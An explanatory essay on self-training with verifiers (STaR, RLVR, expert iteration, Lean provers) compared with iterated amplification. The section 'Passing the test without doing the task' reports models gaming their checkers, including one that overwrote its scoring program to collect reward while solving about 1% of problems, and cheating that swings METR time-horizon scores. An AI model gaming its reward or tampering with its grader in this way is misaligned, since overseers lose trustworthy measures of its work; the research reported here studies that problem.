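Aᵢ is called the advantage. A positive advantage makes an attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. Leaving the format reward aside, if 4 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets about +3.87, so a rare success counts for more. To keep updates small, the algorithm limits how much a single update can change an attempt's probability and penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

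DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts in each, or over five million attempts in all. The model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek used no learned reward model for reasoning tasks because it had found that such models get exploited during large-scale training. The released model, R1, was trained with several methods, including a stage of rejection sampling and ordinary fine-tuning between two stages of reinforcement learning.

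| Method | What it samples | What it keeps | What it updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | One attempt per problem, and a retry with a hint if that fails | Attempts with the right final answer | The original model, in every round |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 100 attempts per problem | Right answers with correct calculations, one per list of equations | The original model, once |
| ReST-EM | 32 or 64 attempts per problem | Up to ten correct attempts per problem | The original model, in every round |
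| RLVR, as in R1-Zero | 16 attempts per problem | Every attempt, weighted by its advantage | The current model, at every step |

By 2026, RLVR had become the standard. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, call it a principal recipe for improving reasoning and trace most open reasoning models to the approach that DeepSeek made popular. Filtering followed by plain fine-tuning is also still used. Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, treat it as the usual way to fine-tune models for mathematics and as the baseline to beat. Their method adds back some of the failed solutions, each followed by a prompt to reflect and a correct solution, so that the training data also shows how to recover from an error.

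### Right answers for wrong reasons

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at five-choice questions, and a filter keeps only the attempts with correct final answers. In 30 attempts the model reasons soundly and gets the right answer. In the other 70 it reasons badly and is right one time in five, or 14 times. The filter keeps 44 attempts, of which 14, or 32%, are unsound.

In general, if a share s of attempts are sound and an unsound attempt is right with probability c, the unsound share of the accepted attempts is

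(1 − s)c / (s + (1 − s)c).

With s at 30%, the unsound share is 54% for a yes-or-no question (c = 1/2). It is about 0.2% for a question whose answer could be any of a thousand numbers, if bad reasoning amounts to a random guess. Zelikman and colleagues warn that yes-or-no questions produce many poor rationales because bad reasoning is often right by chance. They also note that simple tricks, such as picking the choice closest in meaning to the question, can get about 30% on CommonsenseQA without any reasoning. With c at 30%, the unsound share is 41%.

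The filter does help, reducing the unsound share from 70% of all attempts to 32% of accepted ones. Whether further rounds help depends on the questions. If the next model copies the accepted attempts exactly, 68% of its reasoning will be sound. On new questions, its unsound attempts would again be right only one time in five, so the unsound share of accepted attempts would fall to about 9%. But if the model gets the same questions again and has memorized the answers, all its unsound attempts would pass and the share would stay at 32%.

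Zelikman and colleagues published some of the bad rationales that passed the filter, all of which end in the right answer. In one question, a squirrel ran up to its home, and the model had to say where a small dog was likely to be barking. It wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and answered "tree". Another question was where a man might have been while waiting for his wife to arrive from France. The model wrote that people wait for flights at airports, but then gave the answer in the key, "train station". Zelikman and colleagues attribute this rationale to the hints, from which the model had learned that the hinted answer is always right, whatever argument comes before it.

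They nevertheless preferred hints to drawing more attempts at random. More randomness produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and in arithmetic the written working became meaningless. In Singh and colleagues' early trials, by contrast, hints substantially increased the number of right answers with wrong reasoning, so the team dropped them and sampled at random. The two teams used very different models and tasks, so the results don't show which practice is safer in general. Both teams learned about the problem by reading rationales, since accuracy on the training questions would not have revealed it.

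*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to judge the rationales behind correct answers to mathematics problems. The judge found an invalid step in 20% to 40% of the rationales, depending on which of three models had written them. During a run of reinforcement learning, the share with an invalid step stayed near 30% while accuracy rose steadily. That is close to the 32% in the worked example, but the causes must be partly different, because few people or models guess the answer to a competition problem at random. The count also includes solutions that skip steps. It depends on the judge too, and Ding and colleagues observed that many models used as judges flag trivial issues such as an unsimplified fraction.

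When they penalized the flawed attempts, the model improved more slowly at first but did better in the end. Their explanation is that a shortcut to the right answer helps a model until it can solve the problem properly, then gets in the way. *Gazal-R1* (2025), which describes a medical model trained on multiple-choice questions, is closer to the worked example. The model could reach the correct letter through illogical or factually wrong reasoning, which would matter to a clinician reading the explanation.

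Rationales can still improve when the filter never checks them. Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 people to rank rationales for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after STaR training. The raters were 30% more likely to prefer the rationales generated after training. The study was small, but its result is consistent with the arithmetic above, in which filtering removes more unsound attempts than sound ones.

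### Problems the model never solves

The indicator in STaR's gradient is 0 for every failed attempt, so a problem the model fails every time contributes nothing to training, and the model doesn't learn whether any attempt was close. Zelikman and colleagues report that without hints the loop eventually stops solving new problems in the training set. With GPT-2, an older and smaller model, the loop failed to start even on arithmetic.

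RLVR has the same limit, although it also uses failures. If all 16 attempts at a question are wrong, each reward equals the group's mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens when all 16 are right. The model can therefore learn from a wrong attempt only when the same group contains a right one. A group of 16 contains a success about 15% of the time if the model solves the problem once in a hundred attempts, and about 1.6% of the time if it solves it once in a thousand.

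So most of the learning happens on problems of medium difficulty. Singh and colleagues saw the largest gains on questions that the original model got right between 25% and 75% of the time. Developers can try to bring harder problems into that range by giving hints, as STaR does, or by starting with easier problems and working up. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that some outside structure of this kind is necessary, because the problems that most need new ways of reasoning provide no signal.

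### New abilities or more reliable ones

If the filter only reinforces what the model already does, RLVR may make a model more reliable without enabling it to solve anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, using a measure called pass@k. The model makes k attempts at a problem, and the problem counts as solved if at least one attempt passes. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 shows roughly which problems the model can solve at all.

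Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a model solves problem A in 30% of its attempts and problem B in 2% before training. After training, it solves A in 90% of its attempts and never solves B. Its average pass@1 over the two problems rises from 16% to 45%. Its average pass@256 falls from over 99% to 50%, because the original model almost always solved B at least once in 256 attempts.

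Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RLVR-trained models solved more problems in k attempts when k was small, but the original models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics questions, an original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run, accuracy on the training set rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 declined. The original model could also solve almost every competition problem that a trained model solved. By contrast, a model trained to imitate the rationales of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its original at every k, presumably because DeepSeek-R1 used methods the original did not have.

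With enough attempts, a model can reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the rationales for the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the original model had at least one sound rationale for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. They add that a model can't pass a full set of programming tests by guessing, and the curves also crossed on programming problems.

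*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) still makes the objection. It replaces pass@k with a stricter measure that counts a problem as solved only if the rationale and the answer are both correct in the same attempt. On that measure, training with verifiable rewards helped at every k. The disagreement is now partly about who judges the rationales, since an answer key can't. The hand-checked samples favour Yue and colleagues, but they are small.

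The 2026 paper on curricula takes a position between the two. It accepts that standard RLVR mostly shifts probability among solutions the model can already produce, but argues that training on problems in a suitable order can extend what the model can do. Singh and colleagues had earlier found that their fine-tuned PaLM 2 model beat the original at every k they tried. They retrained from the original model in each round and capped the number of solutions per problem, which may have preserved more variety, although nobody has shown that this explains their result. By contrast, *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites work by Morris and colleagues suggesting that RLVR mainly activates latent abilities.

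Yue and colleagues limit their claim to current methods and leave open whether much longer training would change the result. Their main experiments used open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the largest systems of 2026. The dispute also matters less in practice than it may seem to. A model that finds the right answer once in 256 attempts is useless to someone who can't tell which attempt was right, so training it to be usually right on the first attempt is a large gain for the user, even if the training adds no new ability. Whether it adds new ability does matter for a comparison with iterated amplification, because amplification is supposed to let a model answer questions that no single copy could have answered.

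### Passing the test without doing the task

Software tests can accept a wrong program, whereas a correct answer key never accepts a wrong number, because tests run a program on only some of the inputs it might meet. A program that handles those inputs but fails on others gets full reward. Gupta and Joshi report that for 28.5% of the tasks they sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark, a determined search found a patch that was known to be incorrect but still passed the tests. Even a proof assistant, which checks formal proofs mechanically, certifies only the statement as written.

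Checkers also make the opposite mistake. In one audit of 226,000 responses that mathematics checkers had rejected, 38.5% were correct, and most had failed over language, formatting or notation. Gupta and Joshi write ρ⁺ for the rate at which a checker accepts wrong answers and ρ⁻ for the rate at which it rejects right ones. If the mistakes are random, the average reward for a right answer exceeds that for a wrong one by

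J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

As long as J (which is unrelated to STaR's objective) is positive, training still pushes the model towards right answers, but more weakly. In one experiment, the researchers reversed the checker's verdict on 40% of the questions, which makes J 0.2. The model still improved from about 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with no verdicts reversed. But another model collapsed when they reversed 30%.

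Checker errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous, because a model can learn the pattern. In a controlled experiment, the checker wrongly rewarded responses that contained the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. When the same kind of flaw worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. Wider access makes the problem worse. In another experiment, the model could overwrite the program that scored it, and by the end it got its reward that way in 99.9% of cases while solving about 1% of the problems. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether the model can learn to trigger an error matters more than the error rate.

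A flaw in the tests doesn't always teach a model to exploit it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined 2,821 cases in which a model in training had earned a reward from tests that a stricter set contradicted. About 48% of the rewarded programs were actually wrong, with an interval from 36% to 61%. In the other cases, the stricter tests could be at fault, or could have used an input that the task didn't allow. The paper calls this selection rather than learning, because the tests let through faulty programs that the model was already writing, and the model didn't learn to write them to earn the reward.

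The same ambiguity affects measurements of finished models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, meaning the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending only on how it scored cheating. People had to decide what counted as completing the task because the automatic scoring could not settle it.

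## Expert iteration in Go and in formal proof

The rules of a board game settle who has won, while software tests leave room for argument about whether a program works. A proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, is nearly as conclusive as the rules of a game. Researchers have used both kinds of checker for expert iteration, the loop in which a model learns to imitate what a search guided by that model finds. Expert iteration gets better outputs by looking ahead before choosing a move, whereas STaR samples whole answers and discards the wrong ones. Looking ahead makes expert iteration look more like iterated amplification.

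### An apprentice and an expert

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration with the board game Hex. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagons. One tries to connect the top edge to the bottom, and the other the left edge to the right. Only one can succeed, so a program can easily tell who won.

The apprentice is a neural network that takes a position and immediately assigns a probability to every move. The expert is a tree search that explores many continuations before choosing a move. It uses the apprentice's probabilities to select which continuations to explore.

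1. The apprentice plays games against itself, which supplies a set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position and records how strongly it favours each move.
3. A new apprentice trains to predict those preferences.
4. The new apprentice replaces the old one inside the search, which makes the expert stronger.

In the formula Mₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(Mₙ)), the search is the amplification and step 3 is the distillation.

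The search ran 10,000 simulations for each move. A simulation follows promising moves until it reaches a position that is not yet in the search tree, then plays random moves to the end of the game and records the winner. These random playouts are called rollouts. Moves that lead to more wins attract more simulations. The apprentice influences the choice through a bonus for each move a in position s:

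bonus = w · π̂(a|s) / (n(s, a) + 1).

Here π̂(a|s) is the probability the apprentice gives the move, n(s, a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, and w is a constant that Anthony and colleagues set to 100. A move with a probability of 50% starts with a bonus of 50, but after 99 simulations the bonus falls to 0.5. The search therefore depends mostly on the apprentice's probabilities early on and on the simulation results later.

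Consulting the network halved the speed of the search, yet the search with the network won 97% of its games against the search without it. Doubling the number of simulations in the plain search gave a win rate of only 56%, so the network's advice helped much more than the lost speed hurt. Later in training, apprentice networks that chose their moves without any lookahead comfortably outperformed the slow searches that had served as experts in earlier rounds.

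On a small 9×9 board, the final program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former computer champion, when both ran 10,000 simulations per move. A stronger version of MoHex existed, but Anthony and colleagues could not obtain it.

### How AlphaGo Zero works

DeepMind developed the same algorithm independently and applied it to Go with about 100,000 times as much training computation. The result was AlphaGo Zero, which Christiano has read as a proof of concept for iterated amplification. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network f that takes a board position s and produces two outputs:

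(p, v) = f(s).

The first output, p, is a list of probabilities, one for each legal move. It serves as a prior, a first guess before any search about which moves deserve attention. The second output, v, estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

Each simulation in the search starts from the current position and repeatedly picks the move with the largest value of Q + U. Q is the average of the estimates v from earlier simulations that played that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the move's prior probability and N is the number of simulations that have tried it, so the bonus shrinks as N grows, like the one in Hex. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the search uses the resulting v to update Q for every move on the path to it.

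After 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds, the program had counted how often it tried each move. Those counts give a second list of probabilities, π, which is usually much better than p. Looking ahead helps even though v is imperfect, because a position is often easier to judge once a fight over some stones has ended.

Suppose the network gives three moves these probabilities, and the search then distributes its simulations as shown. The numbers are invented for illustration.

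| Move | Prior p | Simulations | Search result π |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 320 | 20% |
| B | 30% | 1,200 | 75% |
| C | 10% | 80 | 5% |

The network liked move A best, but the search found something wrong with it and preferred B. The program usually plays B and carries on until the game is over. The rules then give the winner, z, which is +1 if the player to move in this position went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

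l = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ,

plus a small term that discourages large parameter values. The second part pulls p towards π. In the example, it falls from about 1.12 to 0.69 if the network learns to reproduce the search result exactly. The first part pulls v towards the real outcome. If the network had estimated v = 0.2 and the player lost, the squared error would be (−1.2)², or 1.44.

The program trains its move probabilities on the search results and its value estimate on who won the game. The search is only as good as the value estimates it uses, and the game results correct those estimates. The same loop would produce a program that was extremely good at losing if the programmers swapped the scores for winning and losing.

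Silver and Hassabis (2017) state in *AlphaGo Zero* that their program evaluates positions with its network instead of using rollouts, the random games that many earlier Go programs and the Hex program played out inside their search. This changes where outside information enters. Each Hex rollout ended in a finished game that the rules could score, so the search itself received real results. AlphaGo Zero's search works mainly with the network's own estimates, which are corrected afterwards by the result of the actual game. According to Anthony and colleagues, DeepMind also adopted a new version for generating training games only if it beat the current one, which brought in the rules of Go a second time.

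The first version of AlphaGo Zero started from random play and trained for three days on 4.9 million games against itself. It then won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger version trained for 40 days on 29 million games. Silver and colleagues measured its strength on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means about a 75% chance of winning.

| Player | Elo rating |
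|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which also used human games | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

Without search, the network played its most probable move and was almost as strong as the complete system that had beaten the European champion. Search added 2,130 Elo points. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Distillation had therefore made the network much stronger, but the program still relied heavily on search. The loop could keep improving because each new network only had to make the next search a little better.

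DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero could beat it within 24 hours of training. Because AlphaGo Zero learned from who won each game, it could depart from human judgment where that judgment was wrong.

### What a proof assistant checks

Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, can determine whether a mathematical proof is correct, much as the rules of Go determine who won a game. Someone writes a statement and its proof in Lean's formal language, and Lean checks that every step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and theorems already proved. A small core program called the kernel makes the final decision, regardless of how persuasive the argument sounds.

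A model asked whether n² + n is even for every natural number n might answer "yes" and argue that n² is always even, that n is always even, and that the sum of two even numbers is even. The conclusion is true and the last step is valid, but the first two claims are false, as n = 1 shows. A grader that only compares the final answer with an answer key would accept this argument. Lean would reject it because it requires a proof that n² is always even, and no such proof exists.

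This is why Lean, unlike a multiple-choice answer key, doesn't accept unsound reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. A model might find a formal proof by chance, but the proof is still valid. The chance that unsound reasoning passes, which is c in the earlier formula for the unsound share of accepted attempts, is therefore practically zero.

When Lean rejects a proof, it can report which step failed, but not whether the statement is false or just needs a better proof. As with STaR, a problem that the prover never solves adds nothing to its training data.

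### Finding a curriculum

A Go program that plays against itself always has an opponent of its own strength, so it wins some games at every stage of training. In formal mathematics, by contrast, a prover faced with a statement that is too hard has no obvious way to generate easier ones to tackle first, as Polu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*.

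Their solution was to give the prover many statements of varied difficulty, without proofs. In each round, the current model searches for proofs, Lean checks what it finds, and the model trains on the successful proofs before the next round. Nobody has to sort the statements by difficulty, because the prover will solve the easy ones first and can use what it learns from them on harder ones.

A made-up example shows why the variety matters. Suppose a prover proves 50 of 100 easy statements, 1 of 100 medium ones and none of 100 hard ones. It then trains on those 51 proofs. If that raises its success rate on the medium statements to 20%, the next round produces about 20 medium proofs, and training on these may let it prove its first hard statements. If it had started with only the hard statements, it would have had no proofs to train on.

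Alternating search with learning proved far more statements than search alone did with the same amount of computation. The collection served as a curriculum, with the prover solving increasingly difficult problems without seeing human proofs of them. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) reports that the resulting system solved problems from two American school competitions, the AMC12 and the AIME, and two adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad. These results are modest by the standards of 2026, but later provers use recognizably the same loop of search and learning.

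Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), used a much larger collection. A language model translated about one million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof, whose design follows DeepMind's game-playing programs, then learned to prove these statements through reinforcement learning. It generated proof attempts, Lean checked them, and the outcomes supplied the training signal.

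Many of the 80 million statements probably don't exactly match the original problems. This matters less for training than for a final result, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement, and a prover can learn from a correct proof of it. In a final result, a mistranslation would be a serious error because the proof would not solve the original problem.

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest. Together with AlphaGeometry, a separate geometry system, it solved four of the six, which Nature Asia (2025) equates with a silver medallist's score. Students get nine hours, but the researchers quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) said the result took several days of computation.

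### Splitting a theorem into lemmas

A prover can also make its own easier statements by splitting a theorem into lemmas, smaller results that together imply it. This is the form of proof search most like iterated amplification, because the model proposes subproblems, further calls to the model solve them, and the system combines the solutions into an answer to the original problem.

Here is a split of the theorem about n² + n, written in Lean:

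```
theorem always_even (n : ℕ) : Even (n * n + n) := by
  have even_case : Even n → Even (n * n + n) := sorry
  have odd_case : ¬ Even n → Even (n * n + n) := sorry
  by_cases h : Even n
  · exact even_case h
  · exact odd_case h
```

The first line states the theorem. The two lines that begin with "have" state the lemmas, one for when n is even and one for when it is not. The last three lines combine them, since every number is one or the other. The word "sorry" is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean can already check that the lemmas imply the theorem, but it warns that the proof is incomplete until real proofs replace both placeholders.

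Both lemmas take one line of algebra. If n = 2k, then n² + n = 2(2k² + k). If n = 2k + 1, then n² + n = 2(2k² + 3k + 1). Once the prover has written these arguments in Lean, Lean accepts the whole proof.

The prover could also split the problem differently, by showing that the expression is even for n = 0, where it equals 0, and that going from n to n + 1 adds 2(n + 1), which is even. Lean accepts this proof too and does not rank the two proofs.

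Bad splits fail at different steps. If the prover proposes the lemmas "n² is always even" and "n is always even", the combination goes through, but no one can fill the placeholders because both lemmas are false. If it proposes only the lemma for even n, that lemma can be proved, but the combination fails because nothing covers the odd numbers. A true but irrelevant lemma, such as the fact that 17 is prime, only wastes effort. Lean's result for the finished proof would be the same whether the prover chose its split through insight, imitation or a random guess.

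Checking lemmas separately can let a model complete a proof in far fewer attempts. Suppose a proof has five difficult parts and the model gets each one right 20% of the time, independently of the others. It will write the whole proof correctly about once in 3,125 attempts. If it can state the five parts as lemmas and have Lean check each one, it needs about five attempts per lemma, or 25 in all. This depends on Lean identifying the successful attempt at each lemma, because without a checker the model would have no reliable way to tell which five of its 25 answers to combine.

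The split also eases the shortage of easy statements that Polu and colleagues described. A proved lemma is itself a theorem, so it can serve as training data even if the attempt on the larger theorem fails. If the larger proof succeeds, it contains an example of a useful split as well as the proofs of its parts. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a 2025 system that *NanoProof* (2026) cites, applies reinforcement learning to this kind of subgoal decomposition. The prover can thus use the same verdicts to learn both how to divide up a problem and how to solve one.

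Splitting a problem into parts can help even without training. *MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) describes a system that runs existing language models in three roles, for planning, checking and writing Lean. An outer loop calls them recursively and revises the plan of the proof, not just individual lines. The system samples plans and proofs, and Lean's kernel checks the result, but no model trains on it. This is amplification without distillation, so proving one theorem doesn't make the underlying model better at proving the next.

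MerLean-Prover proved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, a hard contest for American and Canadian undergraduates. On a benchmark of 23 theorems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams, it proved 10, compared with 8 for the strongest published open-source system. It failed to prove the other 13, since a perfect checker doesn't guarantee that a system will find a good split. Li and colleagues conclude that how a system organizes its calls to the model is a central factor, alongside the model's ability. Their tests with smaller models support this, but only on a handful of theorems.

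Other provers have also advanced quickly. In September 2026, a system called Axiom Prover ranked first on a public Lean-hosted leaderboard of hard formalization problems, with 264 solved.

In all these systems, the way a prover splits a theorem affects only whether and how soon it finds a proof, because the theorem is fixed beforehand. In iterated amplification, by contrast, when H splits the question about transit systems, the choice of subquestions helps determine what counts as the better design.

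### Where the guarantee stops

Lean can check that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches what its author meant. A commenter on Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) distinguishes "did I implement what I wrote down?" from "did I write down the right thing?" and notes that formal verification answers only the first.

A formal statement can differ widely from the mathematical claim it is meant to express. Goldbach's conjecture, unsolved since the eighteenth century, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone formalizing it mistakenly added the condition that the number itself must be prime, the statement would be vacuously true, because no even number greater than 2 is prime, and Lean would accept a proof of a few lines. Lean's conventions can cause less obvious errors. For example, subtraction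 of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a formula copied from a textbook can change its meaning.

If a model writes both the statement and the proof, a training loop that rewards accepted proofs also rewards statements that are accidentally easy. Developers can prevent this by fixing the statements in advance, but a person still has to get them right. On the leaderboard hosted by Lean, for example, a program verifies the solutions, while Lean asks for careful review of each new problem before it joins the benchmark.

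A bug in Lean's kernel could also let a false proof through, although the kernel is small so that people can inspect it closely. A more ordinary risk lies in how developers use Lean. A prover that can add its own axioms could assume the theorem it has to prove, so the checking program has to reject unapproved axioms as well as leftover placeholders.

All of this concerns proofs written in Lean, and most mathematics has not yet been formalized there. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of its Astra model had solved ten open problems and afterwards formalized each argument in Lean (quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts, in 372 families of related results, from an unreleased model that had worked on about 4,000 problems. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719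 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), only about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalization.

The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two had taken from it. OpenAI also revised 14 more, in some cases to repair proofs. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* attributes the discovery of the sign error to an internal OpenAI audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

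In the three manuscripts, an error spread through a divided argument because no checker verified each part before the others used it. Two papers relied on a result from the third that was wrong. In a complete Lean development, the faulty step would have failed, and the two papers that depended on it would have been visibly missing that result. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the collection to turn out correct or repairable, but Infobae reports that he worries about the results without a Lean proof, which are more than half.

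Reading the manuscripts by hand is slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty in his own field, number theory. Seven struck him as relevant and only one had a formal verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He expects mathematicians will need time to accept the results.

A Lean proof doesn't always confirm the proof in the paper that comes with it. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, along with a Lean formalization. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two did not correspond. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different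 proofs. If so, Lean has checked one, and mathematicians still have to check the other.

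## The exact difference between the two loops

Christiano and colleagues name "the lack of an external objective" as the key difference between iterated amplification and expert iteration. An appendix to their 2018 paper applies this to the transit planner. If developers had an outside measure of how good a design is, they could let an AI look for whatever predictor scored best on it, and no human would need to split up the question. Without that measure, they can use the human's way of splitting the question to define the task.

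### What each loop moves towards

Let a(x, y) be the probability that a checker accepts answer y to question x. For a perfect answer key, it is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. If the model learns to reproduce the accepted answers exactly, each round changes its probabilities as follows:

pₙ₊₁(y|x) ∝ a(x, y) · pₙ(y|x).

After n rounds, this gives

pₙ(y|x) ∝ a(x, y)ⁿ · p₀(y|x).

Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the model starts out right 10% of the time. The odds of a right answer start at 1 to 9 and triple each round, so accuracy rises from 10% to 25%, 50%, 75% and then 90%. If we swap the two acceptance rates, accuracy falls below 4% after one round and to about 1% after two. The model moves towards the answers with the highest acceptance rate from any starting point that gives them some probability.

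Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a similar result for reinforcement learning that compares a group of attempts with one another. In their model, the outcome depends on Gupta and Joshi's J, the rate at which the checker accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. The model being trained ends up giving right answers if J is positive and wrong ones if J is negative, and it drifts if J is zero. Noise that doesn't change the sign of J affects only the speed. Ten times as much training eventually cuts the remaining errors about a hundredfold with a perfect checker, but only about tenfold with one that sometimes rejects right answers. When Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python, the direction of learning also changed at J = 0.

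Iterated amplification has no a(x, y). Write h for the procedure by which the overseer H turns subanswers into an answer. The model X then trains towards

X(q) ← h(q; X(q₁), …, X(qₖ)),

where q₁ to qₖ are H's subquestions. A checker needs only a question and a proposed answer. H's procedure needs a question and X's answers to other questions, so the target changes when those answers change.

In the earlier worked example, H finds σ⁵(1) by asking X for σ²(1), asking X for σ² of the result, and looking up one more step. Suppose X correctly gives σ²(1) as 7 but wrongly gives σ²(7) as 6. H looks up σ(6), gets 5, and X trains on 5 as the answer. Once X has learned that σ²(7) is 8, H looks up σ(8) and the target becomes 3. H follows the same rule both times, but the target changes, whereas a target taken from an answer key would have been 3 from the start.

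A checker-based loop can also settle at a fixed point, so the difference is not simply that one loop maximizes something and the other settles. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano, 2019) describes AlphaGo Zero as converging towards a fixed point of its own method of improving moves. The program's move probabilities are trained on the results of a search that uses the current network, so those targets shift from round to round much as X's do, but the rule for deciding who won the game stays the same.

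Christiano and colleagues also compare expert iteration to Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, which helps to locate the difference. In its simplest form, Q-learning trains an estimate of how good an action is towards

reward + estimated value of the best next action.

Much of the target is the model's own estimate, but the reward comes from outside the model. In Go, the reward arrives only at the end of the game, and earlier estimates depend on it through the later ones. Iterated amplification also builds its target from the model's own outputs, but that target has no reward term.

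The exact difference is that verifier-filtered self-training, like expert iteration, has a checker that scores complete answers independently of the model's other answers, while iterated amplification has nothing in its loop that does this.

### A mistake in the rule for odd powers

Permutation powering shows what follows from this. Suppose whoever wrote H's program left the final σ out of the rule for odd powers:

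σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

"σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x)" = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

The quotation marks are there because the second line is false. H still asks sensible subquestions, and the system still answers every question about a single step correctly.

The loop now settles on σ⁴(x) as its answer to σ⁵(x). In general, its answer for power n is σᵐ(x), where m is the largest power of two not above n. The proof is by induction on n. For n = 1, the system correctly looks up σ(x), and m = 1. Now take any larger n and suppose the claim holds for all smaller powers. Whether n is 2k or 2k + 1, H asks X to apply power k twice. By assumption, X applies σʲ each time, where j is the largest power of two not above k, so the result is σ²ʲ(x), and 2j is the largest power of two not above n.

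For the same permutation, which takes 1 through 4, 7, 2, 8 and 3 before returning to 1, the results are as follows.

| Power asked for | Right answer | What the faulty loop applies | Its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | σ² | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | σ² | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | σ⁴ | 8 |
| 5 | 3 | σ⁴ | 8 |
| 6 | 1 | σ⁴ | 8 |
| 7 | 4 | σ⁴ | 8 |
| 8 | 7 | σ⁸ | 7 |

Power 6 comes out wrong although the rule for even powers is correct, because H builds it from power 3.

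Only one state satisfies these faulty rules, and training moves X towards it, even away from correct answers. If X correctly answered 3 for σ⁵(1), the loop would treat this as a mistake and train X to answer 8 again.

The training statistics would look good even though most answers were wrong. In the 2018 experiments, the powers fell into five equally likely ranges, from 2–3 up to 32–63. Each range contains one power of two, so the faulty loop would answer about 19% of questions correctly, plus a few more by accident. But the system made the problems harder whenever X matched at least 85% of the answers produced with the help of H′, the model that imitates H. X could match nearly all of those answers, so training would continue to the largest size. Consulting H more often wouldn't help, because H′ would only learn the faulty rule more exactly.

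Now suppose the same H proposes the answers, but X trains only on those that match a correct answer key. The key rejects 8 as the answer to σ⁵(1). If H never proposes anything else, X learns nothing about that question. But developers would see an acceptance rate near zero on most powers, and if X sometimes tried answers of its own, the key would accept the correct answer, 3, whenever X proposed it.

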